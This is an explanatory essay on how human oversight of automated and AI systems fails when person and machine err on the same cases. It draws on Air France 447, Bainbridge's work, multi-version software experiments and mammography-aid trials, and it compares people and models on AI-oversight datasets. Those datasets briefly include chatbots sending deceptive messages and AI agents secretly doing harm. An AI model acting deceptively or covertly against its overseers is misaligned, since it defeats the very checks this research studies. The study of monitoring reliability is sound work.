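# When AI Assistance Fails on the Cases Where People Most Need Help

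## What it means for a person and an AI system to fail together

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks the system's output, or stands ready to take over from it, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. For example, a doctor reads a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious spots, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a programmer reviews code that a language model wrote. Oversight works to the extent that the person and the system go wrong on different cases, because nobody catches the mistake when both go wrong on the same one. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, encountered this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago, and the best-documented example involves an ordinary airliner autopilot.

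### Air France Flight 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two copilots at the controls while the captain took a rest break. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes used to measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

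The copilot who was flying made large side-to-side inputs and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed, and in less than a minute it had left the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that, and everyone on board died.

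The original fault was small. The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds. When the investigators simulated the first minute or so without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side but hardly changed its pitch or its height.

The two copilots were experienced, with 2,936 and 6,547 flying hours, but neither had any training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is very thin. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. A few months before the accident they had also practised a loss of reliable airspeed, but without the fault messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic.

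The BEA studied thirteen other flights on which the same family of aircraft as Flight 447 had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, once for more than three minutes. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and all thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Yet the investigators found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure written for the fault, and four crews did not identify the fault. So competent pilots in general had trouble with the diagnosis, though most kept the aircraft steady. Flight 447 was an extreme outcome of an event that usually ended harmlessly, so it does not show how often crews fail after an autopilot disconnects.

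Strictly speaking, the autopilot made no mistake, since it stopped and signalled that it had. But the fault that stopped it had also taken away the pilots' airspeed readings, so they had to take over with the same bad information. Another automatic aid, the flight director, uses crossbars on the main display to show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished and came back several times. Around the time of the long stall warning, they indicated a climb, when the pilots needed to lower the nose to recover. The BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the copilot.

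The BEA's wider conclusion concerned the assumption by designers and regulators that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. On Flight 447, the failure to steady the aircraft also made it impossible to work out what was wrong, so two defences that had seemed separate failed together. The BEA called this a "common failure mode". French courts have disagreed about who was to blame. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

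### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of trouble a quarter of a century earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that the designer sees the human operator as slow and unreliable, and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing them.

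Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may now be an inexperienced one. Clumsy corrections then add to the workload and make it harder to tell whether the process is swinging because the plant is faulty or because the operator misjudged the last adjustment. The first half-minute of Flight 447's rolling looks much like this, since the BEA found that the copilot's oversized inputs kept it going.

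Knowledge also fades with disuse, since people retrieve quickly what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and a classroom course cannot replace that experience. Operators also rely on short-lived knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build it up. Anyone who must take over in seconds has to act without it, as Flight 447's captain did when he walked back into the cockpit.

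A machine that handles routine conditions hands control to its operator when something is wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier at that moment.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system well. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator also has little basis for overruling it, and can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely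 need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

She wrote about control in process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The paper argues from other people's studies and reports no measurements of its own. Its logic applies only partly to AI tools. A plant operator takes over from a machine, whereas a doctor with a diagnostic program, or a programmer with a code assistant, usually stays in charge of the decision and receives advice. When such a tool meets a case it can't handle, it seldom disconnects with a warning sound. It may instead produce a wrong answer that looks like all its other answers, which makes it more like the flight director than the autopilot.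 Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, add that researchers established the classic effects of automation in trained operators with well-defined jobs. Generative AI gathers the information, analyses it, picks a decision and specifies the action, for people with no training and on any subject. The three researchers consider it an open question whether the old effects hold there, grow stronger or change.

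### Three separate questions

A person's *unaided* performance is how well they do without seeing the AI system's output, and their *aided* performance is how well they do when they see it. A *joint failure* is a case that the person and the AI system each get wrong when working alone. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output, or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice while a machine does the work.

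The worry about people and AI failing together then contains three claims, and each calls for its own comparison:

- Do AI systems fail on the cases that people find hard? Here one compares the mistakes of people working alone with the mistakes of the system working alone, case by case.
- Does wrong advice make people worse on those cases? This takes aided and unaided performance on the cases the system gets wrong.
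- Does using the tool weaken unaided skill on those cases? This takes unaided performance before and after a period of use, preferably next to similar people who worked without the tool.

Joint failure and automation bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a radiologist and a program would both miss a faint tumour when working alone, which is a joint failure. The program does no damage, because the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway, but a hospital that relied on it as a second check gets no protection. Now suppose the radiologist would have found the tumour alone but passes over it because the program marked nothing. This is automation bias, and it can happen on scans that people find easy. The patient's outcome is the same in both cases, and the hospital cannot distinguish them from its record of missed tumours, because the record does not show what the radiologist would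 have done unaided.

Even a tool that is never wrong could cause deskilling, and the loss of skill might not be visible until the tool was unavailable. If the tool is imperfect, deskilling can also create new joint failures without any change in the tool. This happens when a person starts to get wrong a case they used to get right alone, and the tool gets it wrong too. A tool may instead help people if it is strong where they are weak, or if they learn from it.

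Flight 447 is weaker evidence of deskilling than people often take it for. The BEA found that training practices limited pilots' chances to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. But it also found that the two copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. The remedy for that is first-time training, rather than the refresher practice that a faded skill needs.

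### Hard cases and novel cases

A *hard case* is one that a large share of competent people get wrong unaided. An example is a small early tumour hidden in dense breast tissue. Radiologists may have seen hundreds of such tumours, and an AI system may have trained on thousands, but the trace in the image is faint and often looks like healthy tissue.

A *novel case* is one unlike those the AI system was trained on or the person has practised. Such a case is not necessarily hard. For example, when a lorry is carrying traffic lights to a building site, any driver can see that the lights aren't controlling traffic, but a driving system might brake for them if its training data included no similar loads.

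The difference between hard and novel cases matters because they have different causes. If an image barely shows a tumour, every reader, human or machine, works with the same weak evidence. Novelty depends on past experience, which differs between a person and a machine. A case that is new to one may be routine to the other, as in the lorry example, where the driver can step in. The bad situation is a case new to both, such as the first patients with an unknown disease. An event can also be hard for one part of the job but not another. For the crew of Flight 447, losing the airspeed readings in cruise was novel. Judging by the thirteen other crews, working out what had happened was also hard, but keeping the aircraft level mostly was not.

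### How a good average hides a bad result

Hard and novel cases are usually a small part of the work, so an overall score barely reflects performance on them. For example, a hypothetical clinic reads 10,000 scans, 100 of them subtle, and then adopts an AI tool that helps on ordinary scans but misleads on subtle ones.

| Scans | Right, unaided | Right, aided |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary | 9,405 (95%) | 9,702 (98%) |
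| 100 subtle | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| All 10,000 | 9,465 (94.7%) | 9,742 (97.4%) |

Overall accuracy rises by almost three points, so anyone summarizing the results would call the tool a success. But mistakes on the subtle scans increase from 40 to 60. An ordinary trial would probably not reveal this. A test of 500 scans would include about five subtle ones, and the expected drop from three right answers to two would be too small to distinguish from chance.

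Whether the tool improves overall accuracy also depends on where the clinic gets its patients. At a specialist centre that receives puzzling scans from other hospitals, 20% of scans might be subtle. With the same readers, the tool would lower accuracy there from 88% to 86.4%. It starts to lower overall accuracy once subtle scans make up more than about 13% of the work. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but a missed early cancer may do much more harm than a false alarm on an ordinary scan.

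Aviation had a similar problem before 2009. Aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths, and a written procedure existed, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. The good outcomes hid the fact that crews were not using the procedure. Inspections did not help much. The BEA counted about 80 a year at Air France for 350,000 flights, and crews knew what the inspector expected of them. The inspections had never revealed that the two copilots were weak at flying by hand.

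## How shared difficulty multiplies joint failures

Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss one tumour in ten, and its detection program also misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, we can multiply the two rates and expect one tumour in a hundred to be missed by both. But the misses may not be independent, even if neither the radiologists nor the program sees the other's answer. If the tumours that are hard for radiologists are also hard for the program, several in a hundred may be missed by both.

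### When person and machine judge separately

The *difficulty function* h(x) is the probability that a person working alone gets case x wrong, and m(x) is the same probability for the machine. The *case mix* p(x) is how often case x comes up. Averaging h(x) and m(x) over the case mix gives the overall failure rates, E[h] for the person and E[m] for the machine.

If the two judge separately, the probability that both fail on a given case is h(x) times m(x). The joint failure rate is the average of this product over the case mix, and it splits into two parts:

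joint failure = E[h(x)m(x)] = E[h]E[m] + cov(h,m)

E[h]E[m] is the joint failure rate under independence, or one in a hundred for the hospital above. The *covariance*, cov(h,m), measures how much the same cases are hard for both person and machine. For each case, we multiply the difference between h(x) and the person's average by the difference between m(x) and the machine's average, then average the products over all cases. A case that is harder than usual for both raises the covariance. So does a case that is easier than usual for both, because two negative differences multiply to a positive number. A case that is harder than usual for one and easier than usual for the other lowers it. The formula follows because the average of (h − E[h])(m − E[m]) is E[hm] − E[h]E[m].

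For example, a person reads 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 difficult, and gets 40 of the easy ones and 60 of the difficult ones wrong. Here are three hypothetical programs that also get 100 cases wrong:

| Program | Easy cases wrong | Difficult cases wrong | Expected joint failures | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.010 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 5 | −0.005 |

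The three programs are equally accurate, but a person working with program A has four times as many joint failures as with program C. *Excess joint failure* is the joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence. It is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The *rescue rate* is the share of the cases the person gets wrong that the program gets right. Program A is right on 90% of all cases, but its rescue rate is only 80%.

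Excess joint failure cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two failure rates, because two parties cannot fail together more often than the better one fails overall. If each fails half the time, the excess cannot go above 2, but if each fails once in a thousand cases, it could reach 1,000. An excess of 2 is therefore a severe overlap in the first case but a mild one in the second.

Two parties who never communicate can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.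 Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one is evidence that the 60% condition holds, which makes a tail on the other more likely. In the same way, a radiologist's miss is evidence that the tumour was difficult to detect. If the program has trouble with similar tumours, the miss also makes it more likely that the program failed.

### Software written several times over

Eckhardt and Lee studied *multi-version programming*, a method for software that has to be extremely reliable. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, or raises an alarm if two versions disagree. Airbus used a pair of such programs for the slats and flaps of its A310, and the Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg. The argument for the method assumed that the versions fail independently.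 If each version fails once in a thousand runs, two should then fail together once in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, comparing its output with that of a well-tested reference version.

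Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected if the programs failed independently at 127, about a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from Irvine was right more than 99.9% of the time, but its 936 failures included all 323 of those inputs, so its rescue rate as a check on the Virginia program was zero. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same input. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs. Which pairs would overlap could not be predicted from the programs' overall accuracy.

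Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder and lead different people to the same mistake. In a questionnaire, the students had named much the same parts as the most difficult. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and testing catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer, so the mistakes left over are mostly shared.

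This was one small program written by students. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper limits its conclusion to this application and does not call the method useless. When the experimenters formed every possible trio of programs and took majority votes, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001). Some trios were still considerably less reliable than some single programs.

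Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year before the 1986 paper why such a result was likely. They imagined a large pool of programs that competent programmers might write, and called the share of the pool that fails on input x its intensity, which plays the same role as h(x). Draw two programs at random, and both have the same difficulty function. The covariance is then the covariance of a quantity with itself, which is its variance:

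joint failure = E[h]² + var(h)

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs from the same pool will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The excess can be large even when programs rarely fail. Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example with five inputs, where programs fail on 0.58% of runs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of runs, but the true figure is 0.37%, or 110 times as many. Adding the second program still prevents about a third of the failures, reducing the rate from 0.58% to 0.37%.

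Even modest variation in difficulty can multiply joint failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. Majority voting then takes 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while five would seem to be enough if failures were assumed to be independent. If some inputs cause more than half the pool to fail, adding programs makes the vote on those inputs worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

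The proof applies to two parties from one pool, such as two radiologists with similar training, but not directly to a radiologist and a program, which have different difficulty functions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams produce by different methods. They showed that such versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, as with program C in the table above. The covariance between a person and an AI system could therefore be positive or negative, and only measurement can settle which.

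Programs with different origins can still make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding tools in place of students, using five tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

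Many of the programs, across all three languages and several tools, made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the programs came from different tools.

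Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs also failed together on 419 inputs. Voting apparently removed the mistakes unique to one program but left shared ones, which a fourth or fifth program of the same kind might not remove either.

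### When the person sees the machine's output

All this assumes that the parties judge separately, but a radiologist who looks at a scan with the program's marks on it does not. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) adapts the ideas about multi-version software to this situation. The paper examines a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. It considers only patients who have cancer, so a failure means that the reader does not call the patient back for further tests.

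The program's makers intended readers to use it as an extra pair of eyes. The reader would search the films alone, then look at the marks and examine anything missed. If readers kept to this, the covariance formula would describe how often both overlook a tumour. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that they would. Readers may not search and judge in separate steps, and they may judge a spot differently when the program has marked it. The three researchers therefore proposed a model that makes no assumption about how the marks influence the reader. With H for the human reader and M for the machine:

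failure = sum over x of p(x) × [P(H fails given M right) × P(M right) + P(H fails given M wrong) × P(M wrong)]

All the probabilities inside the square brackets are for case x. In practice nobody can estimate them for every single case, so x has to stand for a class of similar cases. The researchers illustrated the model with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
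| Share of cases in real use | 90% | 10% |
| Program wrong | 7% | 41% |
| Reader wrong when the program is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader wrong when the program is wrong | 18% | 90% |

The aided reader fails on 0.93 × 14% + 0.07 × 18% = 14.3% of easy cases and 0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 90% = 60.5% of difficult cases. Weighting the two classes by their shares gives an overall failure rate of 18.9%.

Now suppose the designers can cut the program's failures tenfold, but only on one class of cases. The program's own failure rate follows from the same numbers:

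| | Program wrong | Aided reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program as it stands | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Tenfold cut on easy cases | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Tenfold cut on difficult cases | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The program improved on difficult cases prevents about 18 reader failures per thousand cases. The one improved on easy cases prevents only about two, because readers mostly find the easy cancers whether the program marks them or not. But a buyer who compared the two programs by overall accuracy would choose the one improved on easy cases, since it removes 57 program failures per thousand cases and the other removes 37.

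Strigini and colleagues call the gap between the reader's failure rate when the program is wrong and when it is right t(x). In the example it is 4 percentage points on easy cases and 50 on difficult ones. Rearranging the model gives a second covariance:

failure = E[P(H fails given M right)] + E[P(M wrong)]E[t] + cov(P(M wrong), t)

In the example the three terms are 16.6%, 0.9% and 1.4%. The 16.6% would remain even with a perfect program, because readers sometimes fail on cases the program gets right. The covariance, 1.4%, is positive because the program is wrong most often on the cases where its errors are associated with the largest rise in reader failures. It makes up more than half of the remaining 2.3%, and a calculation using only averages would miss it.

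These calculations treat the 50-point gap on difficult cases as an effect of the program on the reader, which may not be true. The difficult cases could be a mixture of fairly visible tumours that reader and program both find and nearly invisible ones that both miss. Readers would then fail more often when the program fails, even if they never looked at its marks, and improving the program would help less than the example suggests. A trial that records only aided decisions can't distinguish these possibilities. The calculations also assume that readers behave the same way after the program improves, although they might become less attentive.

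### Fifty readers and sixty cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, had better data for telling the effects apart. They reanalysed a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker M1000, an early computer-aided detection program. Fifty readers each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the program's marks and once without, in random order. The original analysis had found no significant effect on the readers' accuracy.

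The new analysis measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. All 50 readers found 18 of the cancers, while half or more missed the 15 that the researchers classed as difficult. They also ranked the readers by discriminating ability, which is the share of cancers a reader calls back minus the share of healthy patients the reader calls back. Six readers stood out from the other 44. Working alone, the program and the readers found these shares of the cancers:

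| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 82.2% (37) | 26.7% (4) | 68.3% (41) |
| 44 less discriminating readers | 89.8% | 29.3% | 74.7% |
| 6 most discriminating readers | 92.2% | 40.4% | 79.3% |

The program lost accuracy on the same cancers as the readers did. Calculating a joint failure rate from the table requires assuming that the program's misses and the readers' misses are independent within each difficulty class. On the easy cancers, the 44 readers miss 10.2% and the program misses 17.8%, so both miss 1.8%. On the difficult cancers, the readers miss 70.7% and the program misses 73.3%, so both miss 51.9%. Weighting the easy cancers by three-quarters and the difficult ones by one-quarter gives a joint failure rate of 14.3% across all cancers.

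If misses were independent across the whole set, joint misses would make up 25.3% × 31.7%, or 8.0%, of the cancers. The actual share is about 1.8 times that, so the excess joint failure is about 1.8. The highest possible value here was 3.2 (1 / 0.317), because the program missed 31.7% of the cancers. The rescue rate is about 43%, although the program finds 68% of cancers overall. About 90% of the joint misses are in the difficult quarter of the cancers.

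These results depend on the case mix. Keeping the readers and the program as they were and changing only the share of difficult cancers gives:

| Share of difficult cancers | Joint misses | Expected under independence | Excess | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.8 | 58% |
| 25% (as in the trial) | 14.3% | 8.0% | 1.8 | 43% |
| 100% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 1.0 | 27% |

If every cancer were difficult, the excess would fall to 1, because the calculation assumes that the reader's and program's errors are independent among difficult cancers. But the reader and the program would both miss more than half the cancers. A check with a low excess can therefore still be unsafe, so judging its safety also requires the joint failure rate.

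A direct count from the same trial avoids the assumption about classes. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports 741 misses in 2,994 unaided decisions about cancers. Of these misses, 427 were on cancers the program also missed, which is again 14.3% of all decisions. (One of the paper's tables labels these counts as aided, but they match the unaided failure rates elsewhere in the paper.) Readers missed 14% of the cancers the program marked correctly and 57% of those it did not. The rescue rate is 42%. The *error correlation*, phi, is about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated.

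The match at 14.3% is partly luck, because the sources give different figures for the program. In the 2005 paper, and in one table of the 2013 paper, it marked 45 of the 60 cancers correctly. In the table of easy and difficult cancers it marked 41, and Povyakalo and colleagues do not explain the difference. With 45, the expected rate of joint misses under independence is 6.2%, and the actual rate is 2.3 times that, instead of 1.8 times, so the overlap is substantial with either count.

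A program that fails on the same cases as its users can still be worth having. For two of the 44 readers working separately without the program, the same arithmetic gives a joint miss rate of about 13.3%, which is probably too low because difficulty also varies within each class. So the program was roughly as good a second check as another reader, even though it missed more cancers than the average reader.

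The joint failure rate is also the lowest miss rate that aided readers could hope for. If the readers had called back every cancer the program marked correctly, and had still found every cancer they found alone, they would have missed only the 14.3% that both they and the program missed. But Alberdi and colleagues report that aided readers missed 24.2%, barely less than the 24.7% they missed unaided. The aided readers missed some cancers that the program had marked correctly and some that they had found alone.

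Povyakalo and colleagues found that the small average effect combined changes in opposite directions. With the program, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). That would lower the six readers' detection rate for difficult cancers from 40% to about 26%, below the other readers' unaided rate. The gain applied to nearly 2,000 readings and the loss to about 90, so in these two groups the program added roughly 32 correct decisions and removed 13. A clinic with more difficult cases or more of the best readers might miss more cancers with the program than without it.

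The loss among the best readers has the weakest support of these findings. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose where to divide the readers and the cancers after seeing where the program appeared to help or harm. This tends to make an effect look larger and more certain than it is. The group also had only six readers, selected because they had done well unaided. People picked for a high score usually do somewhat worse the next time, with or without a program. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader found. But with 50 readers and a p-value of 0.08, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion.

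The evidence that readers and program failed on the same cancers is stronger. The researchers sorted the cancers by difficulty using the same unaided readings that they used to measure the readers' performance, so the readers were bound to do badly on the difficult ones. But the program also did badly on those cancers, and its results played no part in the sorting. The direct count does not use the sorting.

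The size of the overlap may be different in a clinic. The trial's organisers chose the cancers to include both easy and difficult ones, and a third of the patients had cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. The program is also more than twenty years old, so its figures are a historical example, not an estimate for the mammography AI that hospitals use today.

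## Whether cases that are hard for people are also hard for AI

In the British trial of mammogram software, the program missed most of the cancers that human readers missed most often. That result may not hold more widely, because it covers one program and sixty cancers, and people and AI systems can reach answers in very different ways. On other tasks, findings range from a clear overlap in what people and AI find difficult to a reversal, where the cases that are harder for people are easier for AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared and how they chose the test questions.

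### Why the same cases can be hard for both

Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to determine the answer. Suppose 100 patients have scans with the same faint smudge, and 40 of them have cancer. Nobody who sees only the scans can tell the 40 from the 60. Any judge who wants to be right as often as possible will call all 100 healthy and miss the same 40 cancers. So two judges who make the best possible use of the same poor evidence make identical mistakes, even if neither sees the other's answer.

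This also means that error correlation could rise as AI systems improve. A better system makes fewer avoidable mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones that people would also make given the same evidence. Joint failures would not become more common, since the system would be wrong on fewer cases.

Another cause is rarity. A disease that few doctors have seen also leaves few scans to train a program on, so both may fall back on a more familiar diagnosis. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of simple questions that trip up leading AI models, describes such lapses in both people and models. Some models gave the textbook answer to a version of a well-known riddle with a key condition changed. Asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried the question named a real treaty. Rarity produces less overlap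 between what people and AI find hard than poor evidence does, because a person and a system seldom have the same experience.

People's mistakes can also enter an AI system through its training labels, the answers it learns to reproduce. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans overlooked a certain kind of tumour, the program learns to call similar scans healthy. If the same radiologists label the test scans, the test will mark the program correct when it misses these tumours. Only an independent source, such as a later biopsy, would reveal the error.

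A bad answer key can also make cases look hard for both people and AI when they are not. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI models on tasks such as sorting short messages by emotion. One message came from somebody who felt cheated because they supported the family while another person played video games for hours a day. The answer key labeled it "joy", so any person or model that answered "anger" would be marked wrong.

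Two people sorted 48 of these messages and agreed on about half. They matched the answer key 46% of the time, and none of nine language models did better than 43%. But the best embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for other software to compare, matched it 75% of the time. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that it had picked up the labelling habits in the data rather than a better understanding of the emotions.

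### Why different cases can be hard

People and language models read text differently. A teacher can usually decipher a child's phonetic spelling, but a language model receives text in fragments called tokens, and an odd spelling may be split into tokens that were rare in its training. Hardy (2026) suggests in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* that this is one reason language models have trouble marking children's written answers.

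Models have even more trouble with images. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers on their test to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning barely helped with these errors. The researchers asked each model four versions of every question, several times each, and estimated how often it would get sixteen answers in a row right. With more reasoning, this estimate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbol-handling questions, but only from 67% to 70% on images.

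People have limited working memory and get tired. On the same test, where they had pen and paper but no calculator, they did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Such lapses of attention could happen on almost any question, and if they raise a person's failure rate about equally on every case, they add nothing to the covariance between human and machine failures. Some machine failures are also random, since a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

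Training itself leaves models with weak spots. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite competition mathematics problems to make them harder for other models. Some rewrites changed only the wording or the numbers, or added irrelevant detail. On these, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% for the problems that models had originally found easiest, and from 63% to 44% for the hardest. Li and colleagues assumed that such changes leave a problem just as hard for people, but they did not test this, and irrelevant detail can distract people too.

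### Overlap on individual questions

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), compares people and models on each of 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI oversight. For example, raters had to decide whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three paid online raters answered each question unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

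People were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, which is 1.7 times the 13.0% expected if their mistakes were independent (the excess joint failure). The model was right on 41% of the questions people got wrong (the rescue rate), well below its overall accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the 3,163 questions they set aside for testing, phi was 0.41 between people and the models, and 0.60 between the two models. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78% to 79% of these questions when choosing between people and a model, but on only 75% when choosing between the two models. People were slightly less accurate than either model, but they were a better check on Sonnet than Gemini was. They were right on 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and Gemini was right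 on 24%.

The overlap varies widely between datasets. The table covers the test questions, with Sonnet as the model. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies Shi and colleagues report.

| Task (number of questions) | People right | Model right | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71% | 73% | 16% | 8% | 44% |
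| Should a household robot refuse? (511) | 85% | 78% | 12% | 3% | 23% |
| Which of two replies did a user prefer? (412) | 46% | 53% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Is a chatbot's message deceptive? (371) | 47% | 47% | 39% | 28% | 27% |
| Factual questions (240) | 80% | 81% | 9% | 4% | 55% |
| Reasoning puzzles (238) | 40% | 49% | 39% | 31% | 34% |
| Is an AI agent secretly doing harm? (106) | 60% | 69% | 15% | 12% | 62% |
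| When is it right to treat groups differently? (58) | 38% | 84% | 9% | 10% | 86% |

Across all the test questions, people and the model were both wrong 20.9% of the time, compared with the 11.7% expected if their errors were independent. Only about 1.7 points of that gap arise because some datasets are harder than others for both. The other 7.5 points come from people and the model tending to get the same questions wrong within a dataset.

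The robot questions have the lowest rescue rate. The model is right on 78% of them, but only 23% of those that people get wrong. Problems with the answer key may explain some of this. According to the key, for instance, a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance, a label that Shi and colleagues themselves call debatable.

Without seeing the earlier part of the conversation, both the raters and the models did about as well as a coin toss on the questions about users' preferences. Yet phi is only about 0.2, so their errors overlapped only weakly. The earlier example of the 100 scans assumed that both judges would lean the same way, but people and models may rely on different clues when the evidence is this thin.

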